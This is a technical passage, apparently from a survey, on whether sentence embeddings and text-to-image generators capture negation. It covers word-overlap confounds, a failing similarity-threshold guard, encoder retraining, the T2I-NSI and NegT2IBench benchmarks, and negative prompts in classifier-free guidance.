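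Shuffling words is a cruder test of word order. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) measured the angle between a sentence's embeddings before and after various edits. With an SBERT encoder, shuffling some or all of the words turned the embedding by 19° on average, about as much as replacing a word with a synonym (18°). Negation turned it by 38° and a faithful paraphrase by 43°. A gate using this encoder would therefore treat a scrambled sentence as closer to the original than a correct paraphrase. With LLaMA2, a language model not trained to compare sentences, shuffling turned the embedding by 52°, twice as much as paraphrasing (26°).

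### The word-overlap confounder

In most of these comparisons, the sentence that should score low shares more words with the original than the one that should score high. Word overlap is therefore a confounder, since an encoder could do poorly on the test because it misses negation or only because shared words strongly affect its similarity scores.

Frias argues that this pattern comes from how people write. To reverse an instruction, they usually add or replace a word or two, but to restate it in fresh words, they replace most of them. The usual measure of word overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. "Delete the log files after each test run" and "Keep the log files after each test run" share seven of nine words, an overlap of 0.78. "Once a trial finishes, its records must be erased" agrees with the first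 sentence but shares no words with it. In the audit's texts, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

The results from *Sentence Smith* show how much this matters. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases, with the same five kinds of edits in both. The average overlap between a paraphrase and its original was 0.90 in one collection and 0.40 in the other, which ChatGPT wrote.

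| Encoder | Correct, paraphrases with overlap of 0.90 | Correct, paraphrases with overlap of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 (large) | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| MPNet | 91.3% | 70.5% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| SGPT-125M | 76.6% | 38.9% |

LaBSE was the best of the 29 encoders on the first collection but scored close to chance on the second. It did well again in the translation test, where neither English sentence shares many words with the sentence it is compared with. This difference in word overlap may also explain why negation was one of the hardest edits in *Sentence Smith* but the easiest in *ALEE*, although the two tests also use different encoders and filters.

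*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) controlled for the size of the edit by inserting a single word, either "not" or an article such as "the", at random places in a sentence. If an encoder registers negation, "not" should lower the sentence's similarity to the original more than an article does. For LaBSE on English text, the similarity scores for the two edits overlapped by 35% to 56%, so the scores often distinguished them. For MPNet, they overlapped by about 95% or more. The test is rough, since many of the resulting sentences are ungrammatical. MPNet also gave some sentences a cosine near −1 with almost identical copies. This is so unlike its behaviour elsewhere that it suggests a fault in the setup.

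### A test that holds word overlap fixed

To separate wording from meaning, Frias built a set of texts in which each original has four variants. Two keep the decision and two reverse it, and within each pair one variant is worded like the original and the other is worded differently. The sentences and scores below are invented to show the design, using "Delete the log files after each test run" as the original:

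| Variant | Decision | Wording | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the log files after every test run" | Same | Close | 0.96 |
| "Keep the log files after each test run" | Opposite | Close | 0.92 |
| "Once a trial finishes, its records must be erased" | Same | Distant | 0.75 |
| "Once a trial finishes, its records must be preserved" | Opposite | Distant | 0.70 |

An encoder with these scores does register the reversal, because the variant that agrees scores higher than the one that doesn't at either level of overlap. But the usual test compares a closely worded reversal (0.92) with a freshly worded agreement (0.75), and someone who ran it would wrongly conclude that the encoder rates opposite meanings as more similar than matching ones.

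The audit used two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses are the same and one about whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten originals, for 80 pairs in total. Frias matched the overlap before running any encoder because an earlier set of texts written by hand had failed an overlap check. The audit then tested nine configurations of seven encoder models.

In the usual comparison, the encoders looked worse than chance. They scored nearly every text that reversed the original's meaning as more similar to it than nearly every text that agreed with it. The AUC for ranking agreeing texts above reversals was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, and never above 0.04.

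With overlap held fixed, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, depending on the encoder and task. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, scored even higher on the comparison that matters most to a gate, between a complete reversal and a paraphrase. Both texts have an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the encoders reached 0.90 on the hypothesis task and 0.79 to 0.82 on the constraint task. Their embeddings clearly contain usable information about whether two texts agree, and the reputation of embeddings for missing negation comes partly from how people build test sets.

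Overlap also confounded an early analysis in the audit itself, where reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly treated this as a main finding. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

This is encouraging for some encoders, but the evidence is thin. One author designed the audit, a single annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts, most of which are short software or clinical instructions. Each cell has only ten pairs, so the uncertainty is large. For the hypothesis task, the 95% interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 matched comparisons were clearly better than chance. The encoder in the deployed system that the audit examined scored 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks, no better than guessing.

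Wording had a much stronger effect than meaning in every configuration. All nine configurations had an AUC of at least 0.975 for identifying which of two texts shared more words with the original, regardless of whether that text agreed with it. The matched test shows what an encoder can detect, but the usual unmatched comparison better predicts how a gate behaves in use, because the gate receives texts as people write them.

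### What retraining gains and costs

If an encoder already holds some information about negation, giving that information more weight should help. Cao did this without changing the encoder. The method first calculates how much each coordinate $k$ contributes to putting a paraphrase above a negation. With $\bar v_k$ for that contribution, averaged over a set of examples and rescaled, the coordinate gets the weight

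$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weighting favours useful coordinates. Weights learned from just 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the average of the eight newer encoders on the rest of that benchmark from 59% to 74%, and gte-Qwen2-7B from 82% to 87%. As with the matrix that improved CLIP's binding, the gain must come from information already in the embeddings.

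However, the weights transferred poorly. When Cao learned them from simple negations, such as "the horse is not white", the average gain on SemAntoNeg was only about 2 points. Those weights also lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about 1 point. A developer can avoid this drop by keeping the original embeddings for search and applying the weights only where negation matters.

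Truong and colleagues instead retrained MPNet. They had GPT-3.5 negate each of about 31,000 sentences in four ways, using negated verbs ("is not flying"), words like "no" and "never", prefixes ("non-flying") and antonyms ("grounded"). It also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, such as "I will probably go to school". Training pulled the hedged versions towards the original and pushed the negations away. In the earlier example about global warming, the "hoax" sentence's score fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the agreeing sentence's score rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

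| Test | MPNet | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: search with pairs of opposed queries (chance 25%) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: search that excludes something (chance 50%) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| General benchmark: classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General benchmark: clustering by topic | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General benchmark: search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| General benchmark: average of 56 datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

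MPNet's score of 8.1 on NevIR is far below chance because a model that is largely insensitive to the negation ranks the same document higher for both queries. CLIP's image score on Winoground is low for the same reason. The retrained encoder still fails on most of the NevIR pairs. Its average score fell by less than 2 points, and the paper describes its general performance as comparable, but its score for ordinary search fell by about a sixth.

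Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found a similar drawback when they trained encoders on similar sentences with different meanings, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". About a fifth of the training examples contained a negation, a swap or a reversed spatial relation. Search quality fell by 8% to 9% in three small encoders and by 40% in a larger one. The training clearly lowered the similarity of negated and spatially reversed sentences to their originals, but swapped sentences remained harder to separate from the rest.

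The team sees this as support for a built-in conflict between finding texts on a topic and telling near-misses apart, and cites the proof by Kang and colleagues. That proof doesn't rule out an embedding that does both, and the experiment's result has a simpler explanation. In the added examples, the matching text was an exact copy of the original, which teaches an encoder to push apart sentences that differ by a few words but not to keep paraphrases close. Training also took only about four minutes per configuration, so a longer run with real paraphrases might weaken topic search less.

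Ralev and colleagues suggest using embeddings only to find candidates and leaving the final decision to a checker that compares the texts token by token. MaxSim, a popular method for this, finds the best match for each query token in the other text and averages the scores. It gave the near-misses almost perfect scores, because a sentence with swapped words still contains all the same words. A small transformer trained on the full grid of token similarities scored them much lower. But the test contained only near-misses, so it doesn't show how many true paraphrases the transformer would reject.

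### Fixed thresholds in deployed software

A semantic cache, a common similarity gate, stores answers to earlier questions and reuses one when a new question is similar enough. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that a threshold can separate valid from invalid reuse only if the valid cases score higher. Adding a condition to a question, such as "open on Sundays" to a request for restaurants, can change the answer while hardly moving the embedding.

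Frias searched public code for gates of this kind and found 36 candidates. Of the 11 examined by hand, 9 were real gates, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. One automatically merged two entries at 0.95. The sample was not random, so it shows that such gates exist but not how common they are.

The audit then applied five thresholds taken from real software and vendors' advice to the matched texts. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reversals a gate catches and the share of faithful texts it lets through. A gate that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Over all 90 combinations of encoder, threshold and task, scores ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

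Even the encoders that registered reversals did poorly here, because no single threshold suits both closely and distantly worded texts. In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.94 works for close wording but would reject the faithful restatement, while 0.72 works for distant wording but would accept "Keep the log files". In the audit, an encoder's best thresholds for the two kinds of wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.26.

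Two components from popular toolkits had the same problem at their default settings. An answer grader from LlamaIndex accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's redundancy filter discarded between 20% and 90% of documents that disagreed with one already kept. A system that gathers evidence could therefore lose the only document that contradicts the others. None of the four test suites that Frias checked contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meaning, so the developers' own tests would not have revealed the problem.

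### The guard that approved every change

The most direct evidence comes from Frias's test of a production guard that flags a rewritten instruction when its cosine similarity with the original falls below 0.60. The guard caught none of the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, which had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and scored 0.9608.

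The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, which was correct, but it approved every harmful rewrite too, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, almost the same range as the harmful ones. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct answers, had a balanced accuracy below 0.58.

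Negation was not the guard's worst weakness. The table shows the AUC for several kinds of change, in one set of texts that the project already had and another that a separate session of a language model wrote without access to the first:

| Change | Existing texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
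| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUC of 0 means that every weakened instruction scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did. Changes other than negation, such as a tenfold increase in a dose, can be as dangerous as a negation, and a test suite that covers only "not" would miss them. But these texts were not matched for word overlap, so the ranking may only reflect that changing "must" to "should" is a very small edit. It doesn't show that encoders represent obligation less well than negation. The samples are also small, with at most 30 harmful changes of several kinds in each set.

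The audit tested only this deployed system from end to end, and its encoder was one of the weakest in the matched test, so other systems may do better. Developers can find out by testing their own encoder and threshold on matched pairs.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tried three repairs and measured each on the project's existing texts and on the separately written ones:

| Repair | Measure | Existing texts | Separately written texts |
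|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Decide from both cosine and word overlap | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model that reads both texts together and detects contradictions | AUC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Changing the encoder did not help because the natural difference in wording outweighed mxbai's better encoding of meaning. The rule that combined cosine with word overlap looked more promising, and Frias had predicted that it would pass. Its accuracy was 75% on the existing texts but little better than chance on the other set. It worked on the existing texts because the faithful rewrites there shared fewer words with the originals than the harmful ones did, with an average overlap of 0.33 compared with about 0.65. In the other set, overlap for the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so it no longer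 reliably distinguished them from harmful ones.

The contradiction detector's failure is more surprising, because the detector can compare the texts word by word. But its result on the separately written texts is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.71, and comes from one model and 40 rewrites, so it is weak evidence against the general approach of having a model read both texts together.

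Frias also suggests building on encoders trained with negation and hedging data, like the one from Truong and colleagues. This could help with reversals such as "withhold" and "administer". But that training treats a hedged sentence as a match for the original, so it may make an encoder even less sensitive to a change from "must" to "should".

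## Image generators given prompts that contain a negation

An image generator has to draw what a text describes, whereas a similarity gate only accepts or rejects the text. If a user asks for "a desk without a lamp" and the picture contains a lamp, the generator has failed to follow the negation. A negation in the ordinary prompt, rather than the separate negative prompt, affects the picture only if the text encoder represents the negation and the image model acts on it.

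### Paired prompts in T2I-NSI

The largest test of prompts that contain a negation is T2I-NSI, from *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* by Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026). A language model wrote 759,869 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt includes a concept and the other negates it. The negation can be a separate word ("no streetlights"), a prefix or suffix ("unlit") or an opposite ("dirty" for "clean"). The team gave about 152,000 of these pairs to three generators with downloadable weights, and up to 1,200 pairs written by another language model to three commercial generators. Together the six generators made 916,272 images.

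The team scored each pair in three steps:

1. Generate one image from each prompt. Where the generator allows it, start both from the same random noise, so that only the prompt differs.
2. Have three models rate, from 0 to 1, how clearly each image shows the concept. These are CLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and an object detector. They always get a positive description, such as "lit lamp" for the prompt "an unlit lamp", so that their own trouble with negation matters less.
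3. Take the median of the three ratings for each image, and subtract the negated image's median from the positive image's.

With $R^+$ and $R^-$ for the two medians, the negation sensitivity index is

$$\text{NSI}=R^+-R^-$$

It is 1 if the concept appears clearly when requested and disappears completely when negated. The prompts below come from the benchmark, but the scores are invented:

| Positive and negated prompt | $R^+$ | $R^-$ | Index |
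|---|---|---|---|
| A tiger is present in a jungle clearing / is absent from it | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| An ambulance is on the road / is not on the road | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| A covered fish tank / an uncovered fish tank | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The actual averages were close to zero:

| Generator | Pairs | Index | Concept clearly present in both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 151,970 | 0.038 | 15.5% |
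| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 | 13.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 151,970 | 0.020 | 16.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 | 11.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 | 7.7% |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 | 19.3% |

The team tested the commercial generators on different prompts, so it also ran those prompts through the three open models. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 on them and the open models averaged 0.027, so easier prompts do not explain the gap. Midjourney's pairs all used separate negating words, and it did no better than the open models on the same pairs.

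Separate words such as "no" were the hardest form of negation for two of the open models, and for the third they nearly tied with prefixes and suffixes as the hardest. FLUX.2 klein scored 0.058 on opposites and 0.027 on separate words. An opposite such as "dirty" names something the model can draw, whereas "no streetlights" names the thing to leave out.

### Why a low index does not prove misunderstanding

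The ambulance and the fish tank have the same index in the example for different reasons. The generator ignored the negation and drew the ambulance both times, whereas the covered tank was never clear enough for its removal to show. Gautam and colleagues therefore sort the pairs by both scores, counting an object as clearly present at 0.7 or above and absent at 0.3 or below. Between 72% and 74% of the open models' pairs scored below 0.7 on the positive prompt, and for most of these they did not judge whether the negation had worked.

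Taking the median of the three ratings also keeps the index low. CLIP's rating is between 0.58 and 0.63 for most images. For those images, the median can rise above 0.7 only if both other models rate the image that high, and fall below 0.3 only if both rate it that low. Suppose that, when the tiger disappears, the question-answering model's rating drops from 0.95 to 0.05, but the detector's only from 0.65 to 0.62. If CLIP's rating is 0.60 both times, the median falls from 0.65 to 0.60 and the index is only 0.05, although the generator followed the prompt. In the real data, nearly all of the measured suppression came from the question-answering model's ratings. When only CLIP's ratings were used, no open model scored above 0.004.

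Human judgements are better evidence than the automatic measure. People rated 600 pairs of images from FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image. In 6.2% of pairs, they judged that the generator had drawn the concept in one image and left it out of the other when told to, compared with 0.5% by the automatic measure. They judged the concept clearly present in both images in 59.8% of pairs, also far more than the automatic measure did. The automatic measure therefore understates how often these generators succeed, but they still mostly fail.

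The result in the paper's title, that generators rarely invert a negation, is weaker than it sounds. A pair of prompts counts as inverted only if the generator draws the concept when told not to and leaves it out when asked for it. The automatic measure found only five such cases among about 456,000 for open models, and people found three in 600. But generators rarely leave out a concept the prompt requests, and the positive score was below 0.3 in only about 0.6% of pairs. A comparison with prompts that don't mention the concept would be more informative, but T2I-NSI has no such prompts. If "a desk without a lamp" produces more lamps than "a desk" does, the negated mention works as a request, much like affirmation bias in CLIP's scores.

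### Colours and positions in NegT2IBench

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests negated properties and relations, such as "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Every object in the prompt must still appear, so a generator can't pass by leaving out the cup. The benchmark has 4,800 prompts in six categories. The team generated four images per prompt with each of eleven model configurations, or 211,200 images in total.

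A prompt with a negation is often longer than one without, and generators make more mistakes on longer prompts. To separate the effect of negation from that of length, the benchmark varies the number of positive and negated statements independently, from zero to two of each. "A red cup" and "a non-red cup" each contain one statement about one object, so a difference in their scores can't come from the number of statements.

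Fixed rules check each requirement, using a detector to find the objects and other models to identify their colour or material, outline them and estimate their depth. On 600 images that people had judged, these checks agreed with the majority judgement about as well as individual annotators did.

Nine of the eleven configurations scored lower on one negated statement than on one positive statement. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest generator in the test. The average scores differ greatly by category:

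| Category | One positive statement | One negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85.0% | 31.3% | 116.3% |
| Proximity (near, far from) | 45.8% | 43.2% | 89.0% |
| Depth (in front of, behind) | 41.7% | 44.0% | 85.7% |

The sums help to show whether the negation had any effect. An image with the right objects would pass for exactly one of the two prompts, because the checks classify the cup as either red or not red. A generator that ignored "non-" would produce the same mix of images for both prompts, so its two scores would add up to the share of images with the right objects, which is at most 100%. The colour scores add up to 116.3%, so the negation must have kept the named colour out of at least some images. The generators scored 31.3% on the negated colour prompts, and would have scored at most 15% if they had ignored the negation.

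The sum for proximity is below 100%, as it would be if generators ignored the negation and sometimes drew the wrong objects, so the small drop in this category doesn't show that they handle "not near" well. They place objects near or far from each other so unreliably that a negated statement is often true by chance. For depth, there is also a problem with the checks. When they can't determine which object is in front, the positive statement fails and the negated one passes. These cases make up 55.5% of the negated depth statements that passed.

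Across the whole benchmark, 280,067 statements failed. In 41.5% of these failures, the image showed what the prompt had forbidden. Another 25.9% lacked a requested property or relation, and most of the rest had missing or extra objects. The imbalance also held in prompts with one statement of each kind, where the negated statement caused 43% of the failures and the positive one 26%.

Adding statements to a prompt lowered scores, whether or not the statements were negated. The best score fell from 76.3% with one statement to 17.9% with three and 8.4% with four. FLUX.2-dev got 76.3% on one positive statement and 42.6% on one negated statement. If success on each statement were independent, it would get about 33% on prompts with one of each, but it got 22.8%. Some of this shortfall may arise because such prompts usually name an extra object.

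### Replacing the text encoder

These results don't show whether the text encoder or the image model is at fault. Park and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the encoder with NegationCLIP and leaving the image model unchanged. NegationCLIP's text embeddings are still close enough to CLIP's for the image model to use.

One test used 107 prompts such as "a street with no lights". An image counted as correct if it showed the subject and left out the negated concept. Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025) ran a larger test in *TNG-CLIP*, with 2,000 prompts and an encoder they had retrained. To each training caption, they added a statement that an object was absent, taking the object from the caption of a similar image.

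| Generator | New encoder | Prompts and judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NegationCLIP | 107, mPLUG | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| SDXL | NegationCLIP | 107, mPLUG | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| GALIP | NegationCLIP | 107, Gemma 3 | 27.3% | 44.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | TNG-CLIP | 2,000, GPT-4o | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NegationCLIP | NegT2IBench, fixed rules | 14.5% | 14.9% |

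The GALIP result comes from Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues, who reused the 107 prompts but replaced the first judge, mPLUG, with Gemma 3. mPLUG is unreliable. When Elfatairy and colleagues compared it with people, it accepted only 17.5% of the images that the people considered correct. But the gain is about as large with Gemma 3 as with mPLUG, so a poor judge probably doesn't explain it.

In NegT2IBench, the same encoder, NegationCLIP, made almost no difference to the overall score, which includes prompts without a negation. Accuracy on a single negated statement also hardly changed, from 44.1% to 44.3%. However, the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image, was 9.0 for the original encoder and 7.5 for NegationCLIP. The lower scale could have hidden a small gain.

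The kind of negation probably matters more. About two thirds of NegationCLIP's training pairs describe a missing object, but NegT2IBench doesn't test for missing objects. Its prompts use phrases like "non-red" and "is not above", while Park and colleagues' prompts mostly use "no", "not" and "without". Stable Diffusion 1.5 also does poorly without negation, scoring only 36.1% on a single positive statement. An encoder that correctly represents "not above" can't help much if the generator often fails to place a backpack above a parking meter when asked.

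The text encoder is part of the reason older generators draw objects that the prompt excludes. Better text embeddings raised accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points with the image model unchanged, but more than half of the images were still wrong. There is no good evidence yet that the gain extends to colours and positions.

A poorly retrained encoder can also make a generator worse. CoN-CLIP, which gives nearly all negated captions the same embedding, lowered accuracy in all three studies that used it. GALIP with CoN-CLIP left out the negated object in 68.3% of images, compared with 28.5% with the original CLIP, but drew the wanted object in only 27.7%. A test that checked only for the unwanted object would have shown a large improvement.

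### Older encoders and language models

Language models see far more negation in training than CLIP does, so generators that use one as their text encoder might be expected to do better. NegT2IBench includes generators with both kinds of encoder:

| Generator | Text encoder | One positive statement | One negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1% | 44.1% | 80.2% |
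| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9% | 47.5% | 105.4% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 67.5% | 35.2% | 102.7% |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8% |
| FLUX.2-dev (compressed) | Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9% |

The three generators with language-model encoders are much better at drawing what the prompt requests, but they all score lower on negated statements than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often avoids a forbidden property because it fails to produce properties in general, so its higher score doesn't mean it handles negation better. Its two scores sum to 80.2%, which is no evidence that the negation had any effect, while FLUX.2-dev's sum of 118.9% shows an effect of at least 19 points.

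FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image have language-model encoders, but their sums are only just above 100%, so such an encoder isn't enough. The image model also has to learn to use what the encoder provides, and training on captions of what is visible does little to teach this. This would fit the finding by Spingarn and colleagues that several generators, including FLUX.2 Klein, work almost as well when the embeddings carry no context from the rest of the prompt. However, the generators in the table also differ in size, training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect.

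Janus-Pro-7B scored highest on a single negated statement, with 54.8%, and scored 55.2% on a single positive one. It generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. BLIP3-o NEXT, which combines this approach with diffusion, came second on negated statements with 48.7% and had the best overall score. Two models are too few to conclude that generating images piece by piece explains these results.

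GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did best in T2I-NSI, but their developers haven't published enough about them to show whether the text encoder is the reason. Both models date from 2025, so current commercial generators may do better.

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025) are more pessimistic in their survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*. They argue that generators fail at negation, counting and spatial relations because training captions rarely contain negations, attention's continuous weights are poorly suited to discrete logic, and common evaluations reward plausible pictures over correct ones. They conclude that larger models of the same kind won't solve the problem.

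The argument about data is well supported, since the survey reports negations in about 0.4% of COCO captions and 2.5% of CC12M captions. The argument about attention is much weaker, because language models also use attention, and they reliably identified the negated concepts in the queries for LCSE. GPT-Image-1.5's lead in T2I-NSI, though its score was still low, also shows that a model can handle negation better than the open models do. The survey's three authors all worked on T2I-NSI too, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same view.

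### Correcting the embedding before the image is drawn

If neither the encoder nor the image model handles a negation well, software can change the embedding passed between them. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Negation without Confusion*. They observe that some negations are much harder than others. Generators can draw a room without bread, but they tend to put bread in "a bakery without bread". The word "bakery" already suggests bread, so deleting "without bread" from the prompt would not solve the problem.

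Their method, DeRO, works as follows:

1. A language model writes two sets of short descriptions. For "a shoe without laces", one set describes the unwanted version ("a sneaker with clearly tied shoelaces") and the other describes the wanted version in positive terms ("a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper").
2. The generator's own text encoder embeds both sets.
3. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds the main direction that the embeddings in each set share. Let $b$ be the direction for the unwanted set and $s$ the direction for the wanted set, both of length 1.
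4. The method projects the prompt's embedding $x$ onto $s$ and removes the part along $b$. It also does the two operations in the opposite order, adds the results and passes the sum to the unchanged generator.

With $P_s$ and $P_b$ for the projections onto the two directions, the new embedding is

$$\hat{x}=(I-P_b)P_s\,x+P_s(I-P_b)\,x$$

The paper presents the second term as a way to restore the original style. But it recommends a single direction for each set, and the formula then simplifies to

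$$\hat{x}=\big[\,2(s\cdot x)-(b\cdot x)(s\cdot b)\,\big]\,s-(s\cdot x)(s\cdot b)\,b$$

If $x$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the wanted direction $s$ and 0.6 with the unwanted direction $b$, and $s$ and $b$ have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the result is $1.3\,s-0.4\,b$. Its cosine with $b$ falls from 0.6 to 0.22, and its cosine with $s$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

The new embedding is a weighted combination of $s$ and $b$, whatever else the prompt contained. The second term is a multiple of $s$, so it can't restore stylistic details that $s$ lacks. Most of the improvement probably comes from the language model's positive description of the wanted scene. Giving the generator that description as an ordinary prompt would be a useful control, but the paper's main comparisons don't include it.

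The team tested DeRO on 480 prompts with TIFA, a score based on an image model's answers to questions about each picture:

| Generator | Original embedding | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| SDXL | 0.476 | 0.518 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 |

The effect depended strongly on the wording. For FLUX.1, the score rose from 0.450 to 0.951 on prompts containing "empty" and from 0.250 to 0.667 on those containing "without", but fell from 0.845 to 0.765 on those containing "missing".

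The size of the gain is uncertain, because a later table in the same paper gives the full method 0.648 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 0.556 on FLUX.1. The paper does not explain the difference. A study with 32 participants supports the direction of the result. When judging how well the images matched the prompts, participants preferred DeRO 53.6% of the time, a competing guidance method 34.7% and the unmodified generators 11.5%.

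DeRO resembles *SpaceVLM*, which also subtracts an unwanted direction from a wanted one. In GALIP, SpaceVLM's correction raised the share of fully correct images from 27.3% to 59.7%, compared with 44.5% when the encoder was swapped for NegationCLIP. The main tests of DeRO don't compare it with an encoder swap, so they don't show whether it also does better. Both methods use a language model to work out what the prompt excludes before the image model receives anything, so they depend on the language model interpreting the prompt correctly. *Negation without Confusion* reports that poorly chosen descriptions lower the score.

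## Negative prompts and guidance away from a described concept

Negative prompts avoid the problem of negated wording because the user names only the unwanted thing, and a minus sign in a formula replaces the word "not". The formula comes from classifier-free guidance, a method for making images match their prompts more closely.

### Classifier-free guidance

At each step, a diffusion model takes the noisy image $z$ and a description $c$ and predicts the noise in the image, $\epsilon(z,c)$. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthen the effect of the description as follows:

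1. Train one network to predict noise both with and without a description, by randomly replacing the description with an empty one in some training examples. This gives two predictions, $\epsilon(z,c)$ and $\epsilon(z,\varnothing)$.
2. Each prediction indicates which changes would make the image more probable. With $\sigma$ for the noise level, $\epsilon(z,c)\approx-\sigma\nabla\log p(z\mid c)$.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image fits the description is proportional to $p(z\mid c)/p(z)$. The direction that raises this probability is therefore the difference between the two predictions:

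$$\nabla\log p(c\mid z)\approx-\frac{1}{\sigma}\big[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

4. Add $w$ times that difference to the ordinary prediction. With $s=1+w$, this gives

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction. Higher values push images further from what the model would draw without a prompt, which also makes them less varied, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Ho and Salimans treat the argument from Bayes' rule as a motivation rather than a proof, because the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any real classifier.

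### A minus sign outside the encoder

The formula subtracts the prediction for an empty prompt, but it works with any text in that place. A negative prompt replaces the empty one, as Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, set out. With $\epsilon_p$ for the prediction from the ordinary prompt and $\epsilon_n$ for the one from the negative prompt,

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_n+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)=s\,\epsilon_p-(s-1)\,\epsilon_n$$

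The encoder processes the prompt and the negative prompt in the same way, and the subtraction happens only after the image model has made a prediction from each. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) stresses that the method recombines these two predictions rather than subtracting words. A negative prompt therefore doesn't require the encoder to understand "not", but the encoder still has to represent the unwanted thing.

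Suppose a user wants a knight in a hall, without weapons. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one number stand for how strongly a prediction would add weapons to the picture: 0.1 for the empty prompt, 0.4 for "a knight in a hall" and 1.0 for "weapons". The guidance scale is 3. If the generator largely ignores negation, "a knight in a hall, no weapons" might have a value of 0.6 and "no weapons" 0.9. If it handled negation well, the values might be −0.1 and −0.2. The formula then gives these results, where a higher number means more weapons:

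| What the user enters | Generator ignores "no" | Generator handles "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "A knight in a hall", no negative prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "A knight in a hall, no weapons", no negative prompt | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| "A knight in a hall", negative prompt "weapons" | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| "A knight in a hall", negative prompt "no weapons" | −0.6 | 1.6 |

In an ordinary prompt, "no weapons" can add weapons to the image if the generator fails to process the "no". In a negative prompt, the phrase literally means the opposite of what the user wants, but it works almost as well as "weapons" because the generator treats the two phrases alike. If the generator handled negation correctly, "no weapons" in the negative prompt would steer the image toward weapons.

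The last row is predicted from the formula, not measured. It fits Alshehri and colleagues' finding that CLIP ranks photographs almost identically for "a X" and "no X", though they tested only pooled embeddings. The second row is also uncertain, because T2I-NSI had no neutral prompts to show whether a negated mention makes an object more likely to appear.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

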